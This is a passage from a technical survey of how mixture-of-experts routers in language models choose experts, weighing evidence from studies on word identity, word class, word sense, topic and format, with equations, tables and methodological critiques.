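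In gpt-oss-20b, the blind part has 89 times as many dimensions as the visible part, so it would probably hold more information about almost any feature. A fairer comparison would use random parts of the hidden state that are as small as the visible part. Size can't explain the difference between middle and outer layers, though, because each part has the same size in every layer of a model. This difference suggests that surface features influence routing less in the middle of the network than at its ends. They still have some influence in the middle, and the routing choices of all layers together reveal enough about a text that security researchers cited by Wang and colleagues treat them as a privacy leak.

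### Expert paths

If each layer's router sorts tokens coarsely and uses different directions from the others, the combined choices of several layers could sort tokens finely. Ye and colleagues tested this on about ten million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens in gpt-oss-20b. They recorded each token's expert path, meaning its top-1 experts in layers 8 to 16, and grouped tokens with identical paths.

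Many groups included words from more than one language. One contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish "grasa" (fat) and a Chinese term for blood lipids. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon followed visibly different paths in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times. The token is the same in all three, so its identity can't explain the difference. But the annotations are code and the other uses mostly are not, so the paths may reflect the format of the surrounding text as well as the colon's role.

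To find out which part of the hidden state produces such groups, Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer, separately for the visible part, the blind part and the whole state. They grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers, took 100 groups of each kind, and used automated scoring to discard the roughly 5% that had no interpretable theme. In samples of ten tokens, groups based on the visible part contained 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.4 for the whole state and 1.1 for the blind part, whose groups were mostly one token repeated.

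This is good evidence that the visible part brings different words together, but weaker evidence that function unites them. At least 95% of the groups passed the automated check whichever part they came from, so the check didn't distinguish the visible part from the others. The words for fat and sugar also share a topic rather than a grammatical role. The paper is short and reports the grouping experiment for one model.

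*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that tokens concentrate on a small fraction of the possible paths, even in a model with ordinary routing. This is partly inevitable because nine layers of 32 experts allow 35 trillion paths, so ten million tokens could visit at most one in 3.5 million of them. Comparing the tokens that share a path therefore reveals more about what routing follows than counting the paths does.

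Herbst and colleagues found that most single experts are coherent, whereas Ye and colleagues say that paths are coherent but single experts respond to unrelated things. Herbst and colleagues automatically generated descriptions of all the experts in selected layers of three models and scored them by F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses. The descriptions of most experts scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that runs the smallest share of its experts, often exceeded 0.9.

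### Similar states and shared directions

The decomposition concerns one token at a time. Wang and colleagues ask when two tokens will get similar logits. Let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be their hidden states, and let $\Pi_r$ project onto the $r$ directions in which the hidden states of a dataset vary most. Splitting the difference between the two states into those directions and the rest, and applying the triangle inequality, gives

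$$\lVert W x_a - W x_b \rVert \le \lVert W \Pi_r \rVert \, \lVert \Pi_r (x_a - x_b) \rVert + \lVert W (I - \Pi_r)(x_a - x_b) \rVert$$

The last term is small when most of the variation lies in the first $r$ directions. Two states that are close in those directions must then have close logits. But two states with close logits can be very different, because states that differ only in the blind part get identical logits. In measurements on five models, pairs of tokens with similar states always had similar logits, while pairs with dissimilar states sometimes had similar logits too.

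The same pattern holds for whole texts. Wang and colleagues compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones and found that texts with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. Pairs from the same collection had more similar states than pairs from different collections. That is enough to explain an apparent mathematics expert, though this comparison, too, doesn't separate topic from format.

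Their other theoretical result concerns directions that all tokens share. They write the hidden state of token $t$ as $x_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens and the differences $\xi_t$ average to zero. When the logits are small, the softmax is almost linear, and expert $i$'s average share over $T$ tokens is approximately

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_i(x_t) \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N} \left( w_i \cdot \mu - \bar{w} \cdot \mu \right)$$

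where $\bar{w}$ is the average router row. Perfect balance requires the term in brackets to be zero for every expert. The shared direction then raises or lowers all logits equally and has no effect on selection.

Lasy and colleagues argue that balancing small batches scatters subjects over many experts. Their argument therefore extends to any property that the tokens of a batch share, so balancing in itself favours neither content nor style. In a batch of English news articles, the shared properties would include register, while distinctions within the articles, such as that between names and verbs, could still guide the choice of experts.

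The proof assumes small logits and a router trained only for balance, so Wang and colleagues expect a weaker effect in practice. They found signs of it in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which were trained with a balancing penalty, but not in Moonlight or Trinity Mini, which were trained without one. Those two models also used a different training algorithm, Muon, and Trinity Mini's hidden states didn't become more alike with depth, so the missing penalty may not be the only reason for the difference.

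### How routers and experts develop together

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) derives how the router's rows acquire their directions during training. The logit is the product $w_i \cdot x$, so the training signal for the row $w_i$ is a number times $x$. Each input neuron of expert $i$ also takes a product with $x$, so its training signal is another number times $x$. An expert that isn't selected contributes nothing to the output, and its row gets no such signal from that token. Over time, a row and its expert's input weights both become weighted sums of the hidden states that the expert has processed. Common optimizers rescale these updates, so the derivation makes a match between the two likely but doesn't guarantee it.

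On this account, each row reflects the tokens its expert received, with all their properties mixed together. No row starts out as a detector for medicine or for formal prose.

Ahrac and colleagues tested the prediction on the last tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia titles in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Among selected experts, those with higher router scores had input neurons that responded more strongly. The difference between selected and unselected experts varied more by model. Each expert has two sets of input neurons, and in OLMoE both sets responded more strongly in selected experts at every layer. In Qwen only one set did so consistently, while in DeepSeek it was mainly the other set that did.

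A more direct test replaced the trained router in a model with one billion parameters. Each expert kept a running average of the hidden states it had received, and each token went to the experts whose averages were most similar to its own state, with a bias to balance the load. The model's perplexity on training text, a measure of prediction error, was 15.40, which is 2.6% above the 15.01 of a comparable model with a learned router. Routing tokens by their similarity to each expert's earlier tokens thus achieves much of what a learned router does, at least at this size. Accuracy fell most on the rarest tokens.

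Ahrac and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their balancing method. The average cosine similarity between router rows in three layers was about 0.6 with a balancing penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias method. They infer that the penalty leaves the softmax less information for telling experts apart. That doesn't follow from the similarity alone, because a component common to all rows can raise their similarity but cancels in the softmax. The result of Wang and colleagues also gives reason to expect such a component, since balance requires all rows to have the same product with the shared direction.

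Another of their experiments complicates the split into control and content. They kept the same experts selected in OLMoE but removed each expert's own router direction from its input. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the prediction loss by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase from removing each of 32 control directions, so the experts evidently use some of the information the router used to select them.

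*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) reports that different experts handle overlapping regions of the hidden-state space. Even so, the selected experts fitted a token better than matched alternatives in all 18 of the paper's comparisons, typically by 28%.

### Which earlier components determine the choice

A hidden state is the sum of the token's embedding (its initial vector) and everything that earlier layers have added. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, use this to divide each logit by origin. For the router in layer $\ell$, with attention outputs $a^c$ and mixture-of-experts outputs $m^c$ from layer $c$,

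$$z_i = w_i \cdot \tilde{e} + \sum_{c \le \ell} w_i \cdot \tilde{a}^{c} + \sum_{c < \ell} w_i \cdot \tilde{m}^{c}$$

where $e$ is the embedding and the tilde marks the scaling that the layer applies to its input. They measure a component's influence by the variance of its contributions across experts, which is zero for a component that shifts all logits equally.

In four models, including OLMoE and Mixtral, the embedding strongly influenced routing in the first two mixture-of-experts layers, but its influence then faded quickly. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that token identity matters less in the middle layers. After the first few layers, the outputs of earlier experts usually had more influence than those of attention. Context may still matter, because those experts had processed information that attention brought in. The texts were also only 32 tokens long, so attention had little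 context to draw on.

A few experts had a disproportionate influence on routing in later layers. When Li and colleagues removed the contribution of expert 9 in layer 1 of OLMoE, the ranking of the top experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 changed far more than when they removed that of any other expert in layer 1. Some of these influential experts produce extremely large outputs, so their effect may depend more on the size of those outputs than on the text's content or style. A difference in routing at layer 10 may also have begun with a single routing choice at layer 1.

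### A few directions in each layer

A router could in principle follow a single signal. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) construct a one-layer model in which attention stores the sentence pattern and the subject in separate parts of the hidden state, and the router uses only the pattern. "Paris is in France" and "Madrid is in Spain" then go to the same expert, which looks up the country. But when they trained small models on such sentences with standard objectives, the tasks spread diffusely over the experts. Tasks matched experts clearly only when they added an objective that specified which expert the router should use, and accuracy was about the same with or without it. A router may therefore be able to separate signals without learning to do so in ordinary training.

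In a trained model, each layer's router responds only to the few directions in the hidden state spanned by the rows of its weight matrix, so content and style affect expert selection only through those directions. A hidden state may encode formal register clearly without affecting selection if that information lies outside them, while a weaker topic signal along them changes which experts are selected. The next layer's router responds to different directions, so register may matter more than topic there. Averaging over all layers can hide such a reversal, so a claim that routing follows style needs to specify the layer.

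The decomposition also suggests a way to compare topic and register. A researcher could take matched pairs of texts that differ only in topic, and others that differ only in register, then compute the average change in the hidden state for each kind and measure how much it shifts the router's logits relative to one another. Ye and colleagues probed language, token identity and position, but not topic or register, so their results don't show which of those two has the larger effect.

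## Word identity, word class and trigger words

Word identity is the simplest signal a router could follow, because a token's embedding contains it before attention adds any context. Early research found that assigning experts by word alone works well and that trained routers seemed to route in a similar way. Later studies found that context also matters, especially in the middle layers.

### Routing by word alone

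*Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) replaced the learned router with a fixed assignment of each vocabulary token to one expert, chosen before training. The paper compared this with the Switch Transformer, whose learned router also runs one expert per token. On Reddit discussions, with 64 experts in a single layer, the hash model had a perplexity of 23.16, compared with 23.65 for the Switch model and 24.90 for a dense model. With 16 experts in each of five layers, the best Switch model did slightly better than the hash model, at 23.00 against 23.21.

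They also varied the information that determined the expert, again with 64 experts in one layer:

| Basis for the fixed assignment | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Current token, with balanced loads | 23.16 |
| Current token, with similar tokens in different experts | 23.17 |
| Current token, with similar tokens in the same expert | 23.90 |
| Previous token | 24.16 |
| Current and previous token together | 24.19 |
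| Position in the text | 25.07 |

Routing by the current word worked better than routing by its neighbour, and routing by position didn't help. Sending similar words to the same expert gave worse results than separating them, so the benefit didn't come from experts specialising in word classes or meanings.

On a different dataset with a vocabulary of about 268,000 tokens, the hash model's fixed routing did worse than the Switch model's learned routing (32.32 against 31.76, where lower is better). Learned routing also did better than fixed routing in a later comparison in *DeepSeekMoE*.

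### Early routing logs

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, looked for experts that specialised in subjects such as biology and philosophy. They counted how often each of Mixtral's eight experts ran on different kinds of text in the first, a middle and the last layer. The counts were very similar for scientific papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a synthetic mathematics dataset had slightly different counts. In sample texts, however, indentation tokens in Python code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the router showed some syntactic behaviour, though this conclusion is based on a few examples.

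Their other measurement suggests that context affects routing. If the router picked experts at random, two consecutive tokens would have the same top expert 12.5% of the time. The actual rate was 14–15% in the first layer, 24–28% in the middle layer and 20–26% in the last. Consecutive tokens are usually different, so word identity doesn't readily explain the increase. But they share most of their context, and some are fragments of the same word. Uneven use of the experts would also raise the rate.

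*OpenMoE* (2024), a report on a family of open models with 32 experts per layer, gives the strongest early evidence that routing follows word identity. Tokens such as "ed" and "an" went mostly to a few experts, even though they occur in very different sentences, a pattern the report calls "context-independent specialization". Similar words also shared experts. One expert's top tokens included "can", "will" and "would", and another's included "have", "has" and "had". Code went slightly more often to expert 21, which often received equals signs and line breaks, so routing that seemed to follow subject may have followed certain tokens instead.

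These preferences appeared early in training and barely changed afterwards, even when the developers cut the share of code in the data from 52% to 20% and changed the training objective. DeepSeek-MoE showed the same pattern, but Mixtral did not. *OpenMoE* suggests this is probably because Mixtral's developers converted it from a dense model, which would already have learned to represent meaning before it had a router.

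The plots don't establish that context is irrelevant, because they pool all occurrences of a token. If "ed" went to one expert after some verbs and to another after the rest, the plot would still show it going to only two experts. Most of the plots also come from a single layer.

### The same word in different contexts

Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024), in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, tested the claim on Switch models with 8 to 128 experts per layer. They measured how closely the similarity in routing between paired words followed people's ratings of the words' similarity in context. In the encoder, which reads text in both directions, supplying context raised the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.38. In the decoder, which reads from left to right, it rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. The decoder results varied widely, rising from 0.14 to 0.26 with 128 experts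 but falling from 0.30 to 0.15 with 32. Most current chat models have only a decoder, so the clearer encoder result may not apply to them.

More recent evidence comes from Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which runs 8 of 256 experts per layer, write 851 sorting programs from one prompt. They then aligned the programs and computed the Jaccard similarity of the experts selected at corresponding positions. The following values are for programs that compiled to different instructions:

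| Layer | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 38 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

A similarity of 0.71 corresponds to about 6.6 shared experts out of 8, and 0.49 to about 5.2. The gap in similarity between same and different tokens shrinks from 0.61 in the first layer to 0.26 in layer 14, so word identity still matters in the middle layers, but less. Hayashi and colleagues attribute the higher similarity of different tokens there to shared context. Frequently used experts may explain part of it, since one expert in layer 14 ran on 67% of all tokens.

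They also examined 20 pairs of programs that were identical up to a certain token and then diverged. Where both programs had the same token at the same distance after the split, similarity was 0.58 immediately after the split and 0.29 after 200 tokens. The differing context probably caused the drop, since the token and its position were the same. However, such matches fell from 20% of positions to 2%.

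### Word class

Routing could also follow word class, or part of speech, which is more general than word identity. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, ran 5,000 English sentences through six models and recorded the experts selected for each of 116,379 tokens. They then trained a small neural network to predict which of 15 word classes a token belonged to from the experts selected for it in all layers.

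| Model | Accuracy with all selected experts | Accuracy with top expert only |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DBRX | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| OLMoE | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Always guessing "noun", the most common class, would be right 18% of the time, so the paths contain information about word class. But looking up each word's most common class is 91% accurate, which is higher than the result for any of the models. Antoine and colleagues regard their task as harder because the network is given only the experts, not the words. But if the expert path identifies the word, the network could still learn each word's usual class. They split the data by token, so common words such as "the" occurred in both the training and test sets. Testing on words absent from the training set, or comparing "record" as a noun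 and as a verb, would separate the effect of word class from that of word identity.

Punctuation had the most concentrated routing. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts handled 85% of punctuation tokens. Routing by word identity could also explain this, since punctuation consists of only a few distinct tokens. The pattern may also depend on the router's design. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that a modified router spread punctuation and function words over many experts but sent 71% of proper nouns to one expert.

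A bilingual study uses finer categories. In *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, the researchers trained a small English–German model with eight experts in each of four mixture-of-experts layers. They compared routing on three kinds of test words, or probes. Lexical probes were mainly irregular forms, grammatical probes were regular past tenses and auxiliary verbs, and syntactic probes were words that introduce or head subordinate clauses. They measured the mutual information between expert $E$ and category $C$:

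$$I(E;C) = \sum_e \sum_c p(e,c) \log \frac{p(e,c)}{p(e)\,p(c)}$$

This value is 0 if the expert gives no information about the category. With natural logarithms and three equally common categories, its maximum is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, which it reaches if the expert always determines the category. The highest value was 0.115 when training introduced German gradually after English, and 0.260 when training mixed the languages from the start. Both peaks were in the third of the four mixture-of-experts layers.

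For comparison, an untrained router reached 0.027 in that layer and random routing about 0.002. An untrained router is still a linear map of the hidden state, so it can treat words differently without having learned any grammar. When the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed, the peaks were 0.089 and 0.113, and the stronger effect under mixed training was in German instead of English.

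The three categories contain largely different words, so a router that followed only word identity could produce mutual information. The association remained after the researchers accounted for language and, roughly, word frequency, but they acknowledge they didn't fully separate category from token identity. The peak in a later layer may reflect some influence of context, but four layers in such a small model are weak evidence.

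### Reconstructing text from expert selections

If expert selections reveal which word the model processed, a decoder should be able to reconstruct the text from them. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. They recorded the model's selections on 100 million tokens of web text, split into 32-token pieces. Their decoders received only the list of experts that ran, not the router's scores or the hidden states.

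The first decoder, a three-layer neural network, predicted each token from that token's selections alone. On new text, its top prediction was correct 63.1% of the time, and its top ten included the correct token 84.3% of the time. The second decoder, a transformer, used the selections for all 32 tokens together and predicted 91.2% of tokens correctly.

This is possible because the expert selections across all layers can carry more information than is needed to identify a token. One layer can select any of $\binom{32}{4} = 35{,}960$ sets of experts, so its selection contains at most 15.1 bits of information. Distinguishing all 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary takes up to 17.6 bits, slightly more than one layer can provide. Across 24 layers, the theoretical maximum is 363 bits, and the measured entropies add up to 206 bits, or about 8.6 per layer. The actual total is lower than 206 bits because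 the layers partly repeat each other's information, and some of that information concerns context instead of the word.

The result shows that expert selections contain a lot of information about words, but it doesn't show that the router follows word identity itself. Selections based on meaning and grammatical role would also reveal many words, since few words fit a given combination of the two.

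### Why middle layers may seem not to register the word

This result seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' conclusion that token identity doesn't drive expert selection in the middle layers. They found more information about token identity in the router-blind part of the hidden state than in the part visible to the router, but the smaller amount in the visible part can still be enough to affect selection.

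The two studies also cover different layers. Nuriyev and Kulp used selections from the whole network, including the early layers, where the embedding has the most influence, and did not test reconstruction from the middle layers alone. They found that the selections in layers 1 to 7 shared a lot of information, while those around layer 11 shared less with either early or late layers. This suggests that the middle layers sort tokens on a different basis.

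Word patterns are sometimes clearer in middle and later layers than in early ones. In *Self-Routing* (2026), which takes the routing scores directly from part of the hidden state, lists of each expert's most frequent tokens were noisier in early layers. Stable groups of punctuation marks, function words and numbers appeared from the middle layers onward. Such lists are a rough measure because they favour tokens that are common everywhere.

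Weak information about words in several layers can also add up. Roller and colleagues tested models with five hash layers of 16 experts each. Perplexity was 23.74 when every layer used the same assignment of tokens to experts, and 23.21 when each layer had its own. A shared assignment separates the vocabulary into only 16 groups, while five different assignments allow $16^5$, or about a million, combinations, far more than the 8,008 tokens in that vocabulary. A learned router might likewise separate words only coarsely in each middle layer, while the path through all the layers identifies most of them.

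Context can also make a word easy to guess. A decoder that has recovered "the United States of" needs little further evidence to add "America". The transformer could use both this predictability and the routing of neighbouring tokens, so its 91.2% doesn't measure how much a token's own selections reveal. The single-token decoder's 63.1% is a better measure, though a token's selections already reflect some context.

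These explanations could reconcile the two studies. But in the middle layers of the Qwen model that Hayashi and colleagues studied, identical tokens still shared clearly more experts than different tokens did, which counts against the strongest reading of Ye and colleagues' conclusion. Some of this overlap may reflect grammar, since a semicolon or a keyword has much the same role wherever it occurs in C code. Word identity probably has a large influence on routing in the first layers and a smaller one in the middle. Training a decoder on the middle layers alone would test this more directly.

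### Domain experts, driver experts and trigger words

Some words may matter because they signal what the model has to do. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE. It distinguishes domain experts, which the router prefers for one kind of text, from driver experts, which have a large effect on the model's output, though the same expert can be both.

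To find domain experts, they combine how often expert $i$ runs on texts from domain $D$, written $A_i(D)$, with an entropy term based on its weight $p_i(x)$:

$$H_i(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[-p_i(x)\log p_i(x)\right], \qquad S_i(D) = \bigl(1-H_i(D)\bigr)A_i(D)$$

Hu and colleagues interpret low entropy as certainty, but this term is also low when the expert has very little weight. With natural logarithms, a weight of 0.05 gives 0.15 and a weight of 0.4 gives 0.37, so an expert that contributes little can seem more certain than one that contributes a lot. Like the specialization score in *DBES*, $S_i(D)$ can also be high for an expert that runs on everything. When discussing their results, Hu and colleagues treat low scores as signs of specialization, which contradicts their definition.

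To find driver experts, they change the router's logits by one unit and compare the model's original prediction $P$ with the new prediction $Q_i$:

$$\mathrm{CE}_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P \,\Vert\, Q_i\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the right is 0 if the prediction stays the same and grows as the two predictions move apart. The causal test therefore concerns an expert's effect on the output. To link words to experts, the researchers only counted which words the router sent to which experts. Their examples are:

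| Texts | Words linked to domain experts | Words linked to driver experts |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, classified by emotion | dumped, fossil, hot, clean, food | dumped, crazy, panic, jealous, theory |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | revolution, hypertension, treaty | what, how, because, therefore |
| School mathematics problems | average, multiple, percent, sum | sum, minimum, average, maximum |

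Hu and colleagues conclude that domain experts respond mostly to content words, while driver experts respond more often to function words. The exam questions fit this description, but the other two rows don't. "Dumped", "sum" and "average" also appear in both columns. Hu and colleagues also find that words near the beginning of a sentence are more likely to activate driver experts. In English, "what" and "how" often begin a question, so the words themselves could cause this, rather than their position.

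DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy on mathematics fell from 84.6% to 81.3% when the researchers reduced the weights of domain experts, and to 75.8% when they reduced those of driver experts. Increasing the weights of either group raised accuracy to 86.8%. In all three models, the reported mathematics accuracy after an increase is the same for both groups, which would be surprising if the groups contained different experts. These interventions test the experts' importance, not whether particular words trigger them.

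An expert that often runs on "sum" could be responding to the word itself or to a request for addition, which "sum" often signals. A crossed substitution test can separate these explanations:

| Sentence | Contains "sum" | Requests addition |
|---|---|---|
| Find the sum of the two prices. | yes | yes |
| Find the total of the two prices. | no | yes |
| She left a large sum to her nieces. | yes | no |
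| She left a large gift to her nieces. | no | no |

An expert that follows the word should run more in the first and third sentences, and one that follows the task should run more in the first two. An expert that runs more only in the first responds to the combination of word and task. The test would need many such sets, with substitutes that have the same number of tokens as the words they replace. It would also need swaps of words not suspected of being triggers, because any substitution may change the routing somewhat.

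"Sum" and "total" also have similar meanings, so an expert that runs on both may follow word meaning instead of the task. A paraphrase such as "What do the two prices come to?", which requests addition without either word, would help tell these apart. Checking the routing on later words, such as "the two prices", would also help, since a trigger that works only through its own token should have no effect there, whereas a cue to the task might. But an effect on later words wouldn't prove that the task matters, because attention can also pass on the identity of an earlier word.

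*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* comes close to running half of this test. It uses the word "Wait", which DeepSeek-R1 often writes when it reconsiders its reasoning. The researchers found a sparse-autoencoder feature that responded strongly to "Wait" and looked for other words that activated it. These included "probably", "bet" and "attempt", and the router sent most of them to the same small set of experts. This suggests that those experts respond to the uncertainty these words express, not just to one word. But the researchers chose the words because they activated the same feature, so the words' hidden states were already partly similar, and similar states tend to get similar experts. The other half of the test would use "wait" where it expresses no doubt about the reasoning, as in "wait for the bus".

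A single expert may also respond to both a word and a task, which would fit the scattered features that Lasy and colleagues found for each expert. It could run on "sum" in a sentence about an inheritance and on a request for addition that doesn't contain the word. Even a clear response to the word in the third sentence would not rule out a separate response to the task.

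## Word meaning, topic and prompt category

The word "charge" is the same token whether it refers to a bank account or a battery, so a router that followed only word identity would route both uses the same way. Comparing such uses is the most tightly controlled test of content, because the meaning changes while the word stays fixed. Comparisons between whole topics or types of task find larger differences in routing, but the texts being compared also differ in vocabulary and format.

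### One word in two senses

*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* uses 1,000 sentence pairs from Words-in-Context (WiC), a dataset in which both sentences of a pair contain the same target word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, such as "carry" in a sentence about people carrying camping gear and one about sound carrying over water. The researchers recorded which experts each layer of six models selected for the target word.

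| Model | Parameters | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 670 billion | 256 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 128 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 8 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 16 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 billion | 64 | 6 |

In all six, average expert overlap across layers was higher when the word kept its sense (p < 0.001). One sentence in the paper states this prediction backwards, but the reported results are clear.

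The sentences and replacement words in the substitution experiment come from SWORDS, a dataset of possible replacements for words in context. For "forgive" in "Will you forgive me today", the similar replacement is "absolve" and the dissimilar one is "efface". In all six models, similar replacements shared more experts with the original word than dissimilar ones did (p < 0.0001).

These effects are reliable but small. The study plots the average differences in normalised overlap on an axis whose highest mark is 0.06. In DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 0.06 would be about half an expert out of the eight selected. In a Llama 4 model, which selects one expert, the same difference would mean that about six more pairs in a hundred share it. Overlap is also substantial when the word's sense changes. The layer plots for WiC cover values of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for the DeepSeek models and 0.7 to 1 for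 Mixtral. Some of this overlap comes from the prompt template, which puts the same phrase before the target word every time.

The differences are generally largest in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. This is consistent with the weaker influence of word identity in those layers. The Llama results are noisier because each word is routed to only one expert, so two words either share it or don't. The researchers also report a stronger effect in larger models, except in Llama 4 Scout. Six models are too few to establish that trend, especially since the largest also has the most experts.

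Topic may partly explain the WiC result, because sentences that use "carry" in the same sense are more likely to share a topic, such as luggage. Frequency and grammar may contribute to the substitution result, because "efface" is rarer than "absolve" and fits the sentence badly. Matching the sentence pairs for topic and the replacement words for frequency would address both problems. Still, the two experiments together rule out routing by word identity alone, because routing for the same word changes with context, and two new words differ in how closely their routing matches the original word's.

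### Signatures of four kinds of task

Avinash compared whole prompts in OLMoE, using 20 each for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions. Routing signatures had an average similarity of 0.84 within a category and 0.62 between categories, a gap of 1.44 standard deviations. A linear classifier given only the signatures identified the category of 92.5% of held-out prompts, compared with 25% for guessing. Category differences were weakest in the early layers and peaked around layer 13 of 16.

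The simulated random routing gave a similarity between 0.62 and 0.84. A similarity of 0.84 is not high in itself, because by the earlier formula, $T/(T+7)$, random routing over the 32 generated tokens alone would give 0.82. The stronger evidence is that prompts from different categories were less alike than random routing would make them. The study is self-published and covers one model, and its 3,160 pairs of signatures come from only 80 prompts, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

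Avinash also argues that if hidden states differ between tasks, routing must differ too. This doesn't follow, because the hidden states could differ only in ways that don't affect the router's output. The measurements do show that routing differs between the categories, but not which property of the prompts is responsible.

Chance variation due to length can't explain the pattern. If routing were random, two long prompts would look more alike than two short ones, and a long and a short prompt would fall in between. Here, pairs from different categories were less alike than pairs within either category, which random routing could not produce. Length could still have an effect through token position, or because the generated answer counts for less in the signature when the prompt is longer.

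Vocabulary could explain much more. Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most words from expert selections, so a signature probably contains approximate word counts, and word counts easily distinguish Python from a fairy tale. Training the same classifier on word counts would be a useful baseline. The separation is stronger in deeper layers, which is some evidence that vocabulary isn't the only cause, since word identity has the most influence in early layers. Format could still contribute there, because a model may detect it from several lines of indentation or dialogue.

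### Separating subject from format and vocabulary

Zhou and colleagues tested format and vocabulary separately, although they measured important neurons instead of selected experts. For neuron $n$ in expert $i$, the importance score over a set of tokens is

$$I_{i,n} = \lVert d_{i,n} \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \left(g_i(t)\,a_{i,n}(t)\right)^2}$$

where $g_i$ is the router's weight for the expert, $a_{i,n}$ is the neuron's activation and $d_{i,n}$ is the vector through which it writes to the output. A neuron can therefore score highly because the router favours its expert or because it responds strongly once the expert runs.

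The format comparison described earlier averages over sets of the top 1 to 12.5% of neurons for each group of texts. Adding the overlap between different labels in the same format shows how the effect of format compares with that of the label:

| Samples compared | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|
| Same label, same format | 61% for generation, 67% for multiple choice |
| Same label, different format | 35% |
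| Different label, same format | 15% for generation, 21% for multiple choice |

Samples that share only a label have more neurons in common than samples that share only a format, but two of the four labels that occur in both formats, "chat" and "Chinese", aren't subjects. Medicine is a better example because it is a subject. With 6.25% of neurons selected, the sets for free-form and multiple-choice medical texts overlapped by 41 to 52% in five models, more than those for any other pair of groups. Random sets would overlap by about 6%.

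To control for vocabulary, Zhou and colleagues kept only the token types that occurred in every group of texts. Between 6 and 11 types remained, covering 9 to 16% of token positions. Routing overlap between groups rose, from 24% to 48% in OLMoE, so differences in vocabulary had caused part of the separation. But overlap within groups also rose, and the gap between within-group and between-group overlap kept 74 to 91% of its original size. Since the tokens were the same, most of the separation must come from their context.

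That context still includes neighbouring words and the format of the text, and the format comparison does not control for vocabulary. A stronger test would use the same medical and legal material, written both as prose and as multiple-choice questions, and compare routing only for words that occur in all four versions.

### How narrow an expert's role is

If routing depends partly on subject, experts might divide the subjects among themselves, with one for medicine and another for law. The automatic labels from Herbst and colleagues suggest a more varied division. For each expert, they found the 20 text sequences containing its largest weighted outputs. A language model read these, along with the words that the expert's output promoted, and wrote a one-sentence label. The labels fall into four broad roles:

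| Role | Expert | What it handles |
|---|---|---|
| Word parts | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | chemical and biological endings such as "-amine" |
| Syntax | ERNIE-4.5, layer 15, expert 0 | conjunctions such as "and" and "or" |
| Subject | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | patents and legal citations |
| Formatting | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | closing delimiters in LaTeX |

Some experts have labels much narrower than a subject. One in a late layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B handles the administrative geography of Iran, and one in OLMoE completes the rules of role-playing games.

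To score a label, another model call was given 20 texts and had to pick out the 10 on which the expert was active. Accepting all 20 would give an F1 of 0.67, so the reported scores above 0.8 are less impressive than they may appear. The labels also describe an expert only at its most active, and its role may be clear in the texts where its output is largest but less coherent in others.

Herbst and colleagues then tested whether the labels predict what experts do. They wrote 20 sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts. Each sentence had a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the target's score or among the eight largest. Ranking first is more informative, since only eight experts run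 and any of them that helps the target at all will rank in the top eight.

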